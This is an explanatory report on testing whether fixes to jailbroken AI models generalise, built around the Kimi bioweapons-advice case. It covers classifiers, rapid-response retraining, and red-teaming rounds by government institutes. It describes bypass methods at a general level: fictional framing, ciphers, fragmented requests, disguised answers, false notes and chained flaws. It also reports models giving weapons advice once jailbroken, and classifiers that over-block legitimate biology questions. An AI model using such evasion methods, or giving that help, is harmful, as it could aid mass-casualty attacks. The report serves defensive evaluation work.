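# Testing whether fixes to released AI models hold, and estimating the misuse risk that remains

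## What happens when a released model is found to give dangerous help

Companies that offer AI models to the public train them to refuse requests for help with weapons or serious crime, but people keep finding ways around the refusals. When someone reports a workaround, the developer changes the system, which is called a post-hoc mitigation, or fix for short. The developer also has to work out whether the fix stops unreported prompts and how much harm could still result, which is usually harder than stopping the reported prompt.

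In July 2026, Mindgard, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, found that it could manipulate two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, into giving advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. According to Mindgard's account in bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting, the firm emailed Moonshot on July 27, wrote again a week later and published its findings on September 12, but Moonshot made contact only after the BBC had asked it for comment. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the manipulated models went beyond the researchers' questions and would "freely offer up recommendations about other topics that are also nefarious". In Fox News' *Chinese AI model investigated after researcher says it provided instructions for bioweapons*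 (2026), he said the topics also included the nerve agent sarin, malware, terrorist attacks and the downing of aircraft.

Moonshot opened an internal review, told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, and wrote to Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing. It was still investigating on October 1. The case is good evidence that the safeguards failed, but neither news outlet reported that a specialist had checked the advice, so it is weak evidence that anyone could have built a weapon from the answers. Garraghan told Fox News that American models have the same problem, and called it "a fundamental flaw in the technology". Whether he is right depends on what the safeguards consist of.

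### The parts of a deployed system

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts by training on text. In the safety training that follows, the developer may show the model examples of good refusals to imitate, or ask people to compare pairs of answers and then reward the model for producing the kind they prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes both methods in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), along with adversarial training, which uses prompts that testers wrote to deceive the model. All these methods change the weights, so the tendency to refuse becomes part of the model.

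The other safeguards are outside the model. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5. When a classifier flags something, the system may refuse or pass the request to a weaker model, which is called fallback. Fable 5 falls back to one of Anthropic's Opus models. With fallback, people with innocent questions usually still get an answer, and attackers are limited to the help a less capable model can give.

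Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones (false positives). Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because the alternative was to hold the model back until its engineers had built a more precise one. Developers can be more cautious by also blocking a range of requests that are probably harmless, called the "safety margin", but this denies help to some honest users.

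Two slower safeguards rely on the user's history. The developer can log prompts and answers and review them later for patterns that don't show in any single request, and it can ban the accounts of people who seem to be misusing the model. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 users had to let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Log review matters because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an attacker can get past a filter by dividing a dangerous request into steps that look benign, or by spreading the steps over several accounts. Using several accounts also makes bans less effective, since a banned user may already have another one. A rule strict enough to catch patient attackers will also flag some biologists doing legitimate work.

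Developers combine these layers because each one misses some dangerous requests, but how much the combination helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. If safety training and a classifier each miss one dangerous request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, one in a hundred gets through both. If the requests that get past the training also get past the classifier, because the same wording defeats both, the classifier adds no protection and one in ten still gets through.

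### Jailbreaks and catastrophic misuse

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of getting past a model's safeguards by prompting it. The attacker uses the same text box as everyone else and doesn't need to break into the developer's computers or have access to the model's weights.

Models can be jailbroken largely because safety training leaves their knowledge in place. The Frontier Model Forum says this training modifies "surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities". A model learns when to refuse from a finite set of examples, but a request can be phrased in a practically unlimited number of ways. If a request looks unlike any of the examples, the model may use what it knows to answer instead of refusing. Classifiers have the same weakness because they also learn from examples what is harmless and what is dangerous.

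Removing the knowledge would be a more direct remedy, and developers have tried. They can filter dangerous material out of the training text or attempt to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject. Filtering is difficult because weapons and vaccines rely on much of the same biology, and a model may infer what is missing from what remains. Unlearning has proved fragile because a small amount of further training can bring the knowledge back. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks. Garraghan, who tests other companies' models for a living, agrees, even though he and Anthropic, which sells its own models, have commercial reasons to slant their answers in opposite directions.

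Most jailbreaks have no grave consequences. The concern here is catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or enormous economic damage. The Frontier Model Forum's standard case is the creation and deployment of a biological weapon. Large cyberattacks are the other main concern. Anthropic's list of prohibited uses for Fable 5 includes digital sabotage of power, water, transport and medical equipment, and attacks on the systems that route internet traffic. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking are the misuse threats flagged most often in the research literature, and that nearly all the large developers' published safety policies set thresholds for them.

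Some of what Mindgard obtained falls outside this definition. Advice on an assassination is dangerous, but the harm is not on the scale of an epidemic. The boundary is hardest to draw in computer security, because attacking a program and repairing it both start with finding a flaw. A developer that blocked every request to find flaws would hinder defenders as well as attackers.

### The path of a report

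A report first has to reach someone who can act on it, and Mindgard's emails show how easily that fails. Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws. Reports also spread in less orderly ways. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model three days after its launch.

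The developer then tries to reproduce the finding. A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, which makes a single attempt weak evidence. Engineers need to know how often the technique works, on which versions of the model, and whether it still works when the wording changes slightly.

A finding's severity depends mostly on what help the model gives an attacker that other tools do not. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that many of them could identify the same software flaws. It has since drafted a scale for rating severity. The equivalent check for the Kimi answers would be whether they are correct and go beyond what a textbook or search engine supplies. Only specialists in the weapons concerned can judge that, so biological findings take longer to assess than most software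 flaws, which someone can test by running the code.

Next the developer builds the fix and retests the system. The retest has to include the reported technique, and should also include variations on it and ordinary requests. Ordinary requests matter because a fix can cause new problems. For example, the classifier that Anthropic trained in response to the Amazon report flags harmless coding work more often than the previous one. Outsiders may repeat the tests. For Fable 5, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards. The model returned on July 1, nineteen days after its suspension.

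After releasing a fix, the developer monitors logs and new reports for signs that attackers have moved on to another method. If they have, the work starts again. The order of these steps can change in an emergency. Anthropic says that for the most severe jailbreaks it will start putting preliminary measures in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity, so a rough first fix may go out before anyone has tested it thoroughly.

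### What each kind of fix can reach

Retraining a classifier is a comparatively quick repair because it leaves the main model unchanged. The developer adds examples of the reported technique, and of any variations it can think of, and the new classifier should then catch similar requests. A classifier that reads answers has a further advantage over one that reads requests, because a harmful answer has to contain the harmful content however strange the prompt, unless the attacker also gets the model to disguise it. Neither kind does much against a request split into innocent-looking pieces, and neither has any effect on a copy of the model that runs without it.

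Further safety training changes the model's weights, so it is the only one of the developer's fixes that still applies when somebody else runs the new version. But it takes longer than the other fixes and can change the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Like the original safety training, it changes how the model responds but leaves the dangerous knowledge in place.

The easiest change is to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of each conversation. An engineer can add a warning about a newly reported technique within minutes, without any training. But the system prompt is only one of the inputs that affect the model's answer, and a jailbreak that overrides trained refusals may well override a written warning. Businesses that build their own products on a model also commonly write their own system prompts, so a change to the developer's chat service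 may never reach their users.

A developer can restrict who uses a model, rather than which prompts it answers, by checking identities, excluding certain countries, or reserving the riskiest abilities for vetted professionals. Anthropic took the last approach with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and released it only to a small group of trusted partners. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called for the same approach to AI tools capable of advanced biological research. Restricting access works even against undiscovered jailbreaks, provided the attacker is among those shut out. It fails against a malicious insider or a stolen account, and users can get around a country ban with software that hides their location.

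Withdrawing a model stops every jailbreak of it but also ends every legitimate use, so developers treat withdrawal as a stopgap. Users keep any answers they have already saved, and other companies' models of similar ability remain available.

### Hosted and downloadable models

All of this assumes that the developer still controls the system, as it does with a hosted model. The weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners operate, and classifiers there check each request. Once the operator has updated those servers, the new safeguards apply to the next request from any user. Users have nothing to install and cannot keep the old version.

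Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Whoever holds a copy can leave out the classifiers, which are separate programs, and can remove the refusals through fine-tuning, a short course of additional training. Zhang notes that a developer that has released a model's weights can no longer update the filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. Moonshot can repair its own chat service and train the next Kimi model to refuse more reliably, but neither step will change the copies of K2.6 on other people's machines.

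The Kimi case shows how little time a developer may have to withhold a model's weights after someone reports a problem. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes. Judging by its name, K3 Swarm is based on that model. Mindgard sent its first email on July 27. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the weights came out as promised, under a restrictive licence. Even if Moonshot had read the email at once, it would have had at most a few hours to hold them back.

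A released model's size gives some protection against misuse. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Storing them takes about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so running the model requires a rack of specialised hardware. This protection weakens as hardware gets cheaper. Fixing a hosted model may also delay misuse more than it permanently prevents it, because other developers can catch up. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards on one company's model may become obsolete once others train equally capable models without safeguards.

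A model can refuse nearly every plain request for a weapon and still comply with one worded to get past its refusals, so a high refusal rate is consistent with everything Mindgard found. Moonshot's reply to Mindgard leaves open the two questions that any developer in its position has to answer. Does the fix work on more than the prompts in the report? If some attacks still succeed after the fix, how much risk of catastrophic harm remains?

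## What it means for a fix to generalise

A fix generalises if it also blocks dangerous requests that its builders did not use to make it. The term comes from machine learning, where a system generalises if it gives right answers on examples it was not trained on. Fixes generalise to different degrees, because a new request can differ from the reported one by a few words or in almost every respect.

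Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the company's research on safety classifiers, explains their purpose with two recipes: the classifier should allow mustard and block mustard gas. For a harmless stand-in, suppose that mustard itself were dangerous and that a developer had forbidden its model to give recipes for any condiment. A tester reports that the model refuses a plain request for mustard but supplies the recipe when asked to write a scene in which a cook teaches an apprentice. The developer trains a classifier on this report. Tests of the classifier can then move away from the report step by step, like the rungs of a ladder:

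1. The same prompt. The tester sends the reported request again, word for word.
2. A rewording. The cook becomes a grandmother and the apprentice her grandson.
3. The same technique with another request. The cook teaches the apprentice to make ketchup.
4. A new technique for the same harm. The tester drops the scene and asks for the mustard recipe in a cipher, or spreads it over several innocent-looking questions.
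5. Another language, file type or setting. The request for a scene arrives in Finnish or as a photograph of handwriting, or it is one step in a long job for an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools.
6. An adaptive attacker. Someone who knows that the developer now looks for cookery scenes keeps trying other approaches and changes method after each refusal.

A fix can pass any of these tests and fail the next. A list of banned prompts blocks the original prompt but misses the grandmother version. A classifier that recognises fictional mustard lessons may miss fictional ketchup lessons, and one that recognises every fictional cookery lesson doesn't help against a cipher. The order of the tests is only rough, because a classifier that checks the model's answers might catch the mustard recipe however the user asked for it, and still miss the same recipe in Finnish.

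Real fixes fail in the same way. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the full paper behind Anthropic's summary, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to refuse attacks that had worked on it, and found that the training did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to computer code. A high figure for one test is therefore no guide to the others. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how the classifier does against new techniques.

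### Memorising and over-blocking

A classifier that had only memorised the reported prompts would block all of them and produce no false positives, but it would stop no other attacks. Testers can detect memorisation with a held-out test, which uses attacks that the developer kept out of the training data. If the classifier does much better on the reported attacks than on the held-out ones, it has mostly learned the reported prompts.

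Over-blocking is harder to notice because it looks like success on any test that contains only attacks. A filter that refuses every request would pass all six tests above, including the one with an adaptive attacker, but it would make the model unusable. Milder over-blocking is more likely in practice. For example, the mustard classifier may have learned to block every scene set in a kitchen, which would stop the ketchup request but also a scene in which the cook teaches the apprentice to sharpen a knife. Evaluators should therefore report a false-positive rate with every block rate, and include harmless requests that closely resemble the attack in the test.

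The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested had this problem. Invited testers attacked it for thousands of hours and none found a universal jailbreak, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Some of its resistance to attack probably came from refusing so many requests. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. An average over all users can obscure many more refusals for the few whose work is close to the forbidden subject.

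A fix can also score well because the model is too weak to follow the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a capability threshold for attacks that require a model to decode or follow a disguised instruction. A model below the threshold misreads the prompt, so its harmless answer is not evidence that it is safe. Once a model is capable enough to follow the disguised instruction, it will comply if its safety training did not include that kind of disguise. A developer could therefore credit a fix when a cipher attack fails, then find that the same attack works on its next, more capable model.

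*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a defence's measured effect also depends on how testers define and detect a successful jailbreak. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) ran 3,312 test cases on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under a yes-or-no rule, 22.6% of the attacks succeeded, but the rate rose to 52.7% when partial leaks of harmful information counted in proportion to their severity. A developer that changed its scoring rule between the test before a fix and the test after it could report an improvement that the fix had not produced.

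### The rapid-response experiment

Anthropic now extends fixes beyond the reported prompts using a method that goes back to a November 2024 experiment, which it partly funded. Because no defence had yet stopped every attack, the researchers measured how much a defender could learn from very few examples. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, covered six known attack strategies and three target models. The strategies included gradual escalation over several messages, requests in cipher, requests hidden in a programming task, and prompts that a second AI system refines until one works. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each strategy, adapted its safeguards, and then faced new attacks.

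All the defences began with jailbreak proliferation, in which the researchers gave a language model one observed attack and had it write new prompts that used the same strategy to make a range of harmful requests. In the mustard example, the language model would read the scene with the cook and write one about ketchup, another about relish and so on. The researchers generated up to a thousand attempts per strategy. This turns a single report into a training set that covers rewordings and other requests made with the same technique.

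The researchers compared five ways of using these variants:

- Guard fine-tuning retrained an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- Guard few-shot left the classifier's weights alone. With each incoming prompt, it showed the classifier the five known attacks that most resembled it.
- The embedding defence converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fitted a simple statistical rule to separate attacks from harmless prompts.
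- The regex defence had an AI model write text patterns and blocked any prompt that matched one of them.
- The defence prompt added a short reminder of the model's principles to the end of the user's message.

Guard fine-tuning did best. After one example of each attack strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks using the same strategies (the in-distribution test), and by a factor of more than 15 on unfamiliar variants of those strategies (the out-of-distribution test). If 240 attacks of each kind had succeeded before the fix, fewer than one of the familiar attacks and fewer than 16 of the unfamiliar ones would have succeeded after it.

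The researchers described the increase in refused harmless requests as modest, based on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It was modest partly because, after training, they adjusted the classifier's threshold so that the system refused the same share of prompts as before. They made that adjustment on the training data, so refusals of new harmless prompts could still rise. WildChat also consists mostly of everyday conversation, so it is a weak test of whether the system would refuse a working virologist's harmless requests.

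Averaged over both tests, adding the maximum number of variants lowered the attack success rate against guard fine-tuning from 12% to about 1.3%. The improvement came from variety rather than the amount of training, because the researchers repeated the one observed prompt in the comparison without variants until the training set was equally large. More variants roughly halved the success rate against the regex and embedding defences. The defence prompt worked better than guard fine-tuning when there were no variants, but it hardly improved as they were added and ended up worse.

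The quality of the variants mattered less consistently. Attacks against guard fine-tuning succeeded about 40% less often when the variants came from the strongest generating model (405 billion parameters) rather than the weakest (8 billion), though not every step up in ability helped. The other defences gained little from stronger models. Some variants also strayed from the example. One kept the style of the attack but made a harmless request, for a household device to warn neighbours of an emergency. A classifier trained on many such prompts may learn to block the style whatever the request, so generating variants can itself cause over-blocking.

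### From the benchmark to a deployed system

Anthropic has since adopted the method. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the company's safeguards against weapons misuse are adequate, describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from Sharma and colleagues' programme of invited attackers. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variants from the earlier half and trained a classifier on the variants. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

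Dividing attacks by date resembles a developer's real position, since developers build a fix from past attacks and need it to stop later ones. But all the prompts came from one programme, in which the attackers pursued the same ten target questions. The attackers in the later half were also trying to beat the old classifier, because the new one did not yet exist. The test therefore provides good evidence about rewordings and familiar techniques and some evidence about new techniques, but it cannot measure how people would have adapted to the new classifier.

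The system wrongly blocked 21.5% of graduate-level biology questions from the GPQA benchmark, up from 17.9%. Anthropic attributes the rise to more blocking of general biology and expects that training on additional harmless biology would reduce it.

The method is also fast. Anthropic could produce a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, though deploying it sometimes took days. Fast repair is most useful when an attacker needs a jailbroken model's help for weeks, and much less useful when a single answer could do serious harm, because the damage may be done before anyone reports the jailbreak. Anthropic expects some attacks to get around such retraining entirely and to require a different kind of protection.

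### How far away the unseen attacks were

"Out of distribution" means that the test examples differ systematically from the training examples, in a way the researchers choose. In RapidResponseBench, the unfamiliar attacks were still related to the six strategies the defender had seen, so they fall somewhere between the ketchup scene and a wholly new technique. The factor of 15 shows that a fix can work against attacks somewhat different from its examples, but it doesn't predict how well the fix would work against a seventh strategy.

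*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trains detectors on four public collections of prompts and tests them on five others, whose attacks differ in phrasing and structure. This is stricter than shuffling all nine collections together and setting some prompts aside at random, which puts near-copies of the training prompts into the test. But a new collection may contain only attack techniques that also appear in the training collections.

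Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing new techniques. They tested their chemical-weapons classifier on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used only methods and disguises not among the variations in its training data. Some were entirely new, and some were aimed specifically at systems with classifiers. The guarded system blocked 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. Together with the small rise in refusals of ordinary conversations, this is strong evidence that the classifier generalises to unfamiliar techniques. The main limit is that the company's own staff assembled the test from published methods and their own ideas.

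Real-world attacks may differ more from those a fix was built for, because attackers abandon the methods it stops and share the ones that still work. A classifier that blocks 95% of a fixed collection of attacks may eventually face mostly the kinds in the other 5%. Persistence also matters. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites results from HarmBench, a standard set of attack tests, in which defences held automated attacks to single-digit success rates but failed more than 70% of the time against people who attacked over several messages.

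Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how fast a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month only. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining the detector weekly on its own judgments, without human labels, reduced the misses from 4% to 0.3% while flagging one harmless prompt in a thousand.

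This is encouraging for developers who retrain often, since it suggests that most new jailbreaks in that period closely resembled old ones. But Piet and colleagues found that the method fails when a completely new attack appears, because the detector labels the attack harmless and is then trained on that wrong label. Their data also consisted only of single messages written by people. And they assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, which would not be true of someone who wants a weapon badly enough to study the safeguards.

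A second line of defence was a monitor that identifies jailbreaks by their effect. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attaches the jailbreak to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some machine-generated attacks that the detector had missed.

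### Transfer to new kinds of attack

Whether a fix works against a seemingly new attack depends partly on how new the attack really is. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most jailbreaks recombine a limited set of skills. They compiled a dictionary of these skills from known attacks and trained models on many combinations of them, which made the models more resistant to attacks that were not in their training data. If this is right, a developer does not need to foresee every future jailbreak. The mustard scene combines fiction with the role of a teacher, and a model that has learned to recognise both might also recognise them in a fictional school exam.

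Fixes seem to transfer more easily to new subjects than to new techniques. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a defence for a small model that accepts images and text. The defence removes a pattern in the model's internal activity that appears when a jailbreak moves the model from refusing to complying. The researchers derived the pattern from one category of harm, such as financial harm or violence, and tested the defence on four others. Average attack success stayed within 1.8 percentage points of the standard version's result. But detectors that look for attacks in a model's internal activity have often failed on types of attack that were missing from their training.

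Unusual formats are a known weak point. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses the established term "mismatched generalization" for jailbreaks that exploit kinds of text, such as encoded requests, that appeared in a model's original training but hardly at all in its safety training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an early case in which ciphers got past the safety training of GPT-4, a 2023 model, almost every time. Adding translated and disguised examples to the training data helps to the extent that the developer can anticipate the disguises.

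Current safeguards also detect suspicious wording better than harmful purposes. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju designed each attack to test a particular layer of defence. On their severity-weighted measure, attacks aimed at filters for literal wording in the request scored 13%, while those aimed at checks on the answers scored 72 to 79%. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, attacks that framed the request as legitimate or asked for the answer in a structured format tended to succeed more often than those that altered the request's surface form. A fix that detects only the wording of a report is therefore weakest against the changes attackers find most useful.

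Anthropic eventually needed more than new examples to fix its own classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design, which had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a request through a longer harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the answer classifier, which could not see the request. These attacks also made the model less capable. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% in one example and to 32% in another. The gap between the two lower scores worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find versions that weakened the model less.

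They responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request that produced it. In tests, attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system over 695,000 queries and two in the new one over 226,000. The new system's rate was about half the old one's, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. After further changes to reduce the cost, the final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the earlier classifiers, and in more than 1,700 hours of attacks nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all the target questions. Because the final system blocked less, over-blocking is unlikely to explain its resistance to attack. Testers in the company's paid programme had also found no such jailbreak in an intermediate version, but Cunningham and colleagues later learned that experts outside the programme had found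 some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

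## How a fix is retested, and by whom

The result of a retest depends on who attacks the repaired system, what access they have and how long they spend. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, missed jailbreaks that other experts later found. Retests take from minutes to months, and the slower methods generally give better evidence because they give the attacker more chance to try something the developer did not think of.

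### Tests a developer can run alone

The developer can start by resending each reported prompt several times. The fix has failed if any of them still works. Even if none does, the fix may block only those exact prompts, or they may be failing for an unrelated reason, for example because the system has already flagged the tester's account.

A regression suite is a stored set of past attacks that engineers run again after every change. It catches weaknesses that come back when somebody retrains the model or replaces a classifier. OpenAI ran such tests on GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tested the model on a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks. Attacking AI models had written these prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to do badly on them. This makes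 progress between versions look larger than it is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may also exist because the attacks were developed against earlier models.

As a held-out test, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each fixed set from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. A pass proves more if that model differs greatly from those that did supply it. Two attacking models from the same company may well use the same tricks and miss the same weaknesses.

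Stored prompts also cannot react to a refusal. Another of Astra's tests used automated attackers that read the model's answers and changed their approach over several messages. OpenAI scored the results by attack budget. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all *n*. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in its training. But the test left out the classifiers that surround the model in the finished product.

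OpenAI ran a much larger search on the whole system before it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The search used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on A100s, a standard AI chip, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). That equals about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI then tested the best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that take the model hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made further changes.

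The fall to zero is a replay result, because OpenAI already knew the attack when it made the changes. A new search of the same size against the strengthened system would have been a harder test. Automated search also depends on the methods and scoring rules its designers chose, so it can use a great deal of computing time without trying a kind of attack they did not foresee.

### Testers from outside

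People who know how a fix works can attack the assumptions behind it. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from June 3, 2026, looking mainly for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks conversations and told them immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers have neither advantage, so a bypass found this way may be much harder to find from outside. For the same reason, it is better evidence of safety when these testers find no bypass than when testers without this access find none.

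OpenAI reported that it had mitigated all of these testers' findings before launch. Many of the testers had worked on its earlier models. That experience saved them time, but it may also have made them less likely to try something unfamiliar, which is a reason to add newcomers to each retest.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a valid weakness. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams with deep technical knowledge find subtle weaknesses. Bounties can also continue after release. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests using one as a continuous signal of risk, so that developers can react when attacks become easier.

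It is hard to tell why a bounty programme receives few reports. The safeguards may be strong, the reward may be too low, or the best participants may have moved to another company's programme. People who intend to use a jailbreak, or who can sell it for more than the bounty, also have no reason to report it.

Government testers can add knowledge of national security that private testers rarely have. CAISI, which retested Fable 5, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have done most of this work. Both rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. Their involvement can mislead the public, who may take it as approval of a released product when the testers saw only a prototype or an earlier configuration.

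### AISI's rounds of attack and repair

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out computer tasks for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave AISI versions of the models with some guardrails removed, let it switch off individual safeguards to test the others, and stopped the system from banning AISI's accounts.

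AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering or how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining classifiers. It also tested its monitors against universal jailbreaks that AISI had found by hand and by automated methods. Several weaknesses were faulty settings in the product that let harmful content pass in or out without triggering moderation. A test of the model alone would have missed them.

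AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they triggered many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably have been noticed and eventually banned, though this is less likely if the attacker uses several accounts. OpenAI also counted more than 5,000 hours spent testing its biological safeguards over three campaigns, not including AISI's work.

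CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in the same period shows why testers should also combine weaknesses. Its team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When the team combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, the attack succeeded about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This attack targeted users rather than seeking dangerous help from the model, but a misuse safeguard can also block each attack method when tested separately and fail when the methods are combined.

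Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI successive versions of its classifiers before and after it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, read about their design and practise on unprotected models. They found that they could get requests past the classifiers by attaching false notes, using ciphers or breaking harmful text into innocent-looking fragments. Anthropic patched the weakness to false notes and improved its detection of ciphers and fragmented text. For one universal jailbreak, which encoded harmful conversations, it restructured the safeguards because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place.

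The Decoder's 2026 article *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from independently confirming that the final fix worked.

AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and they appeared to leave its abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. These results are strong evidence that the fixes did not generalise to expert attackers who could see the monitor's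 reasoning and the exact wording of the policy. They are weaker evidence of how long an outsider would need to find a jailbreak.

Experts' advantage over automated attacks may also be shrinking. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### AISI's evaluation principles

AISI has also published advice for developers on what a good evaluation should contain. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps:

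1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what assumptions this relies on.
2. List the planned safeguards: those that prevent harmful answers, those that keep attackers from using the system at all, and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, for instance from red teaming, fixed tests and automated attacks, and have third parties produce or assess some of it.
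4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim made in the first step, and share the reasoning with outsiders who can criticise it.

A developer that states the requirement before retesting a fix cannot choose a standard it already knows the fix will meet. Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a high refusal rate in internal tests. That reply would not satisfy this step, because it did not specify which attackers the safeguards were supposed to stop.

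The principles set no pass mark, so two developers could follow them and reach different verdicts on the same evidence. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends that companies report in a standard form how easily testers can bypass their safeguards, with a separate judgment for each way they offer the model. It also recommends that they report how they reassess the safeguards after new findings.

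### Whether repairs survive a new version

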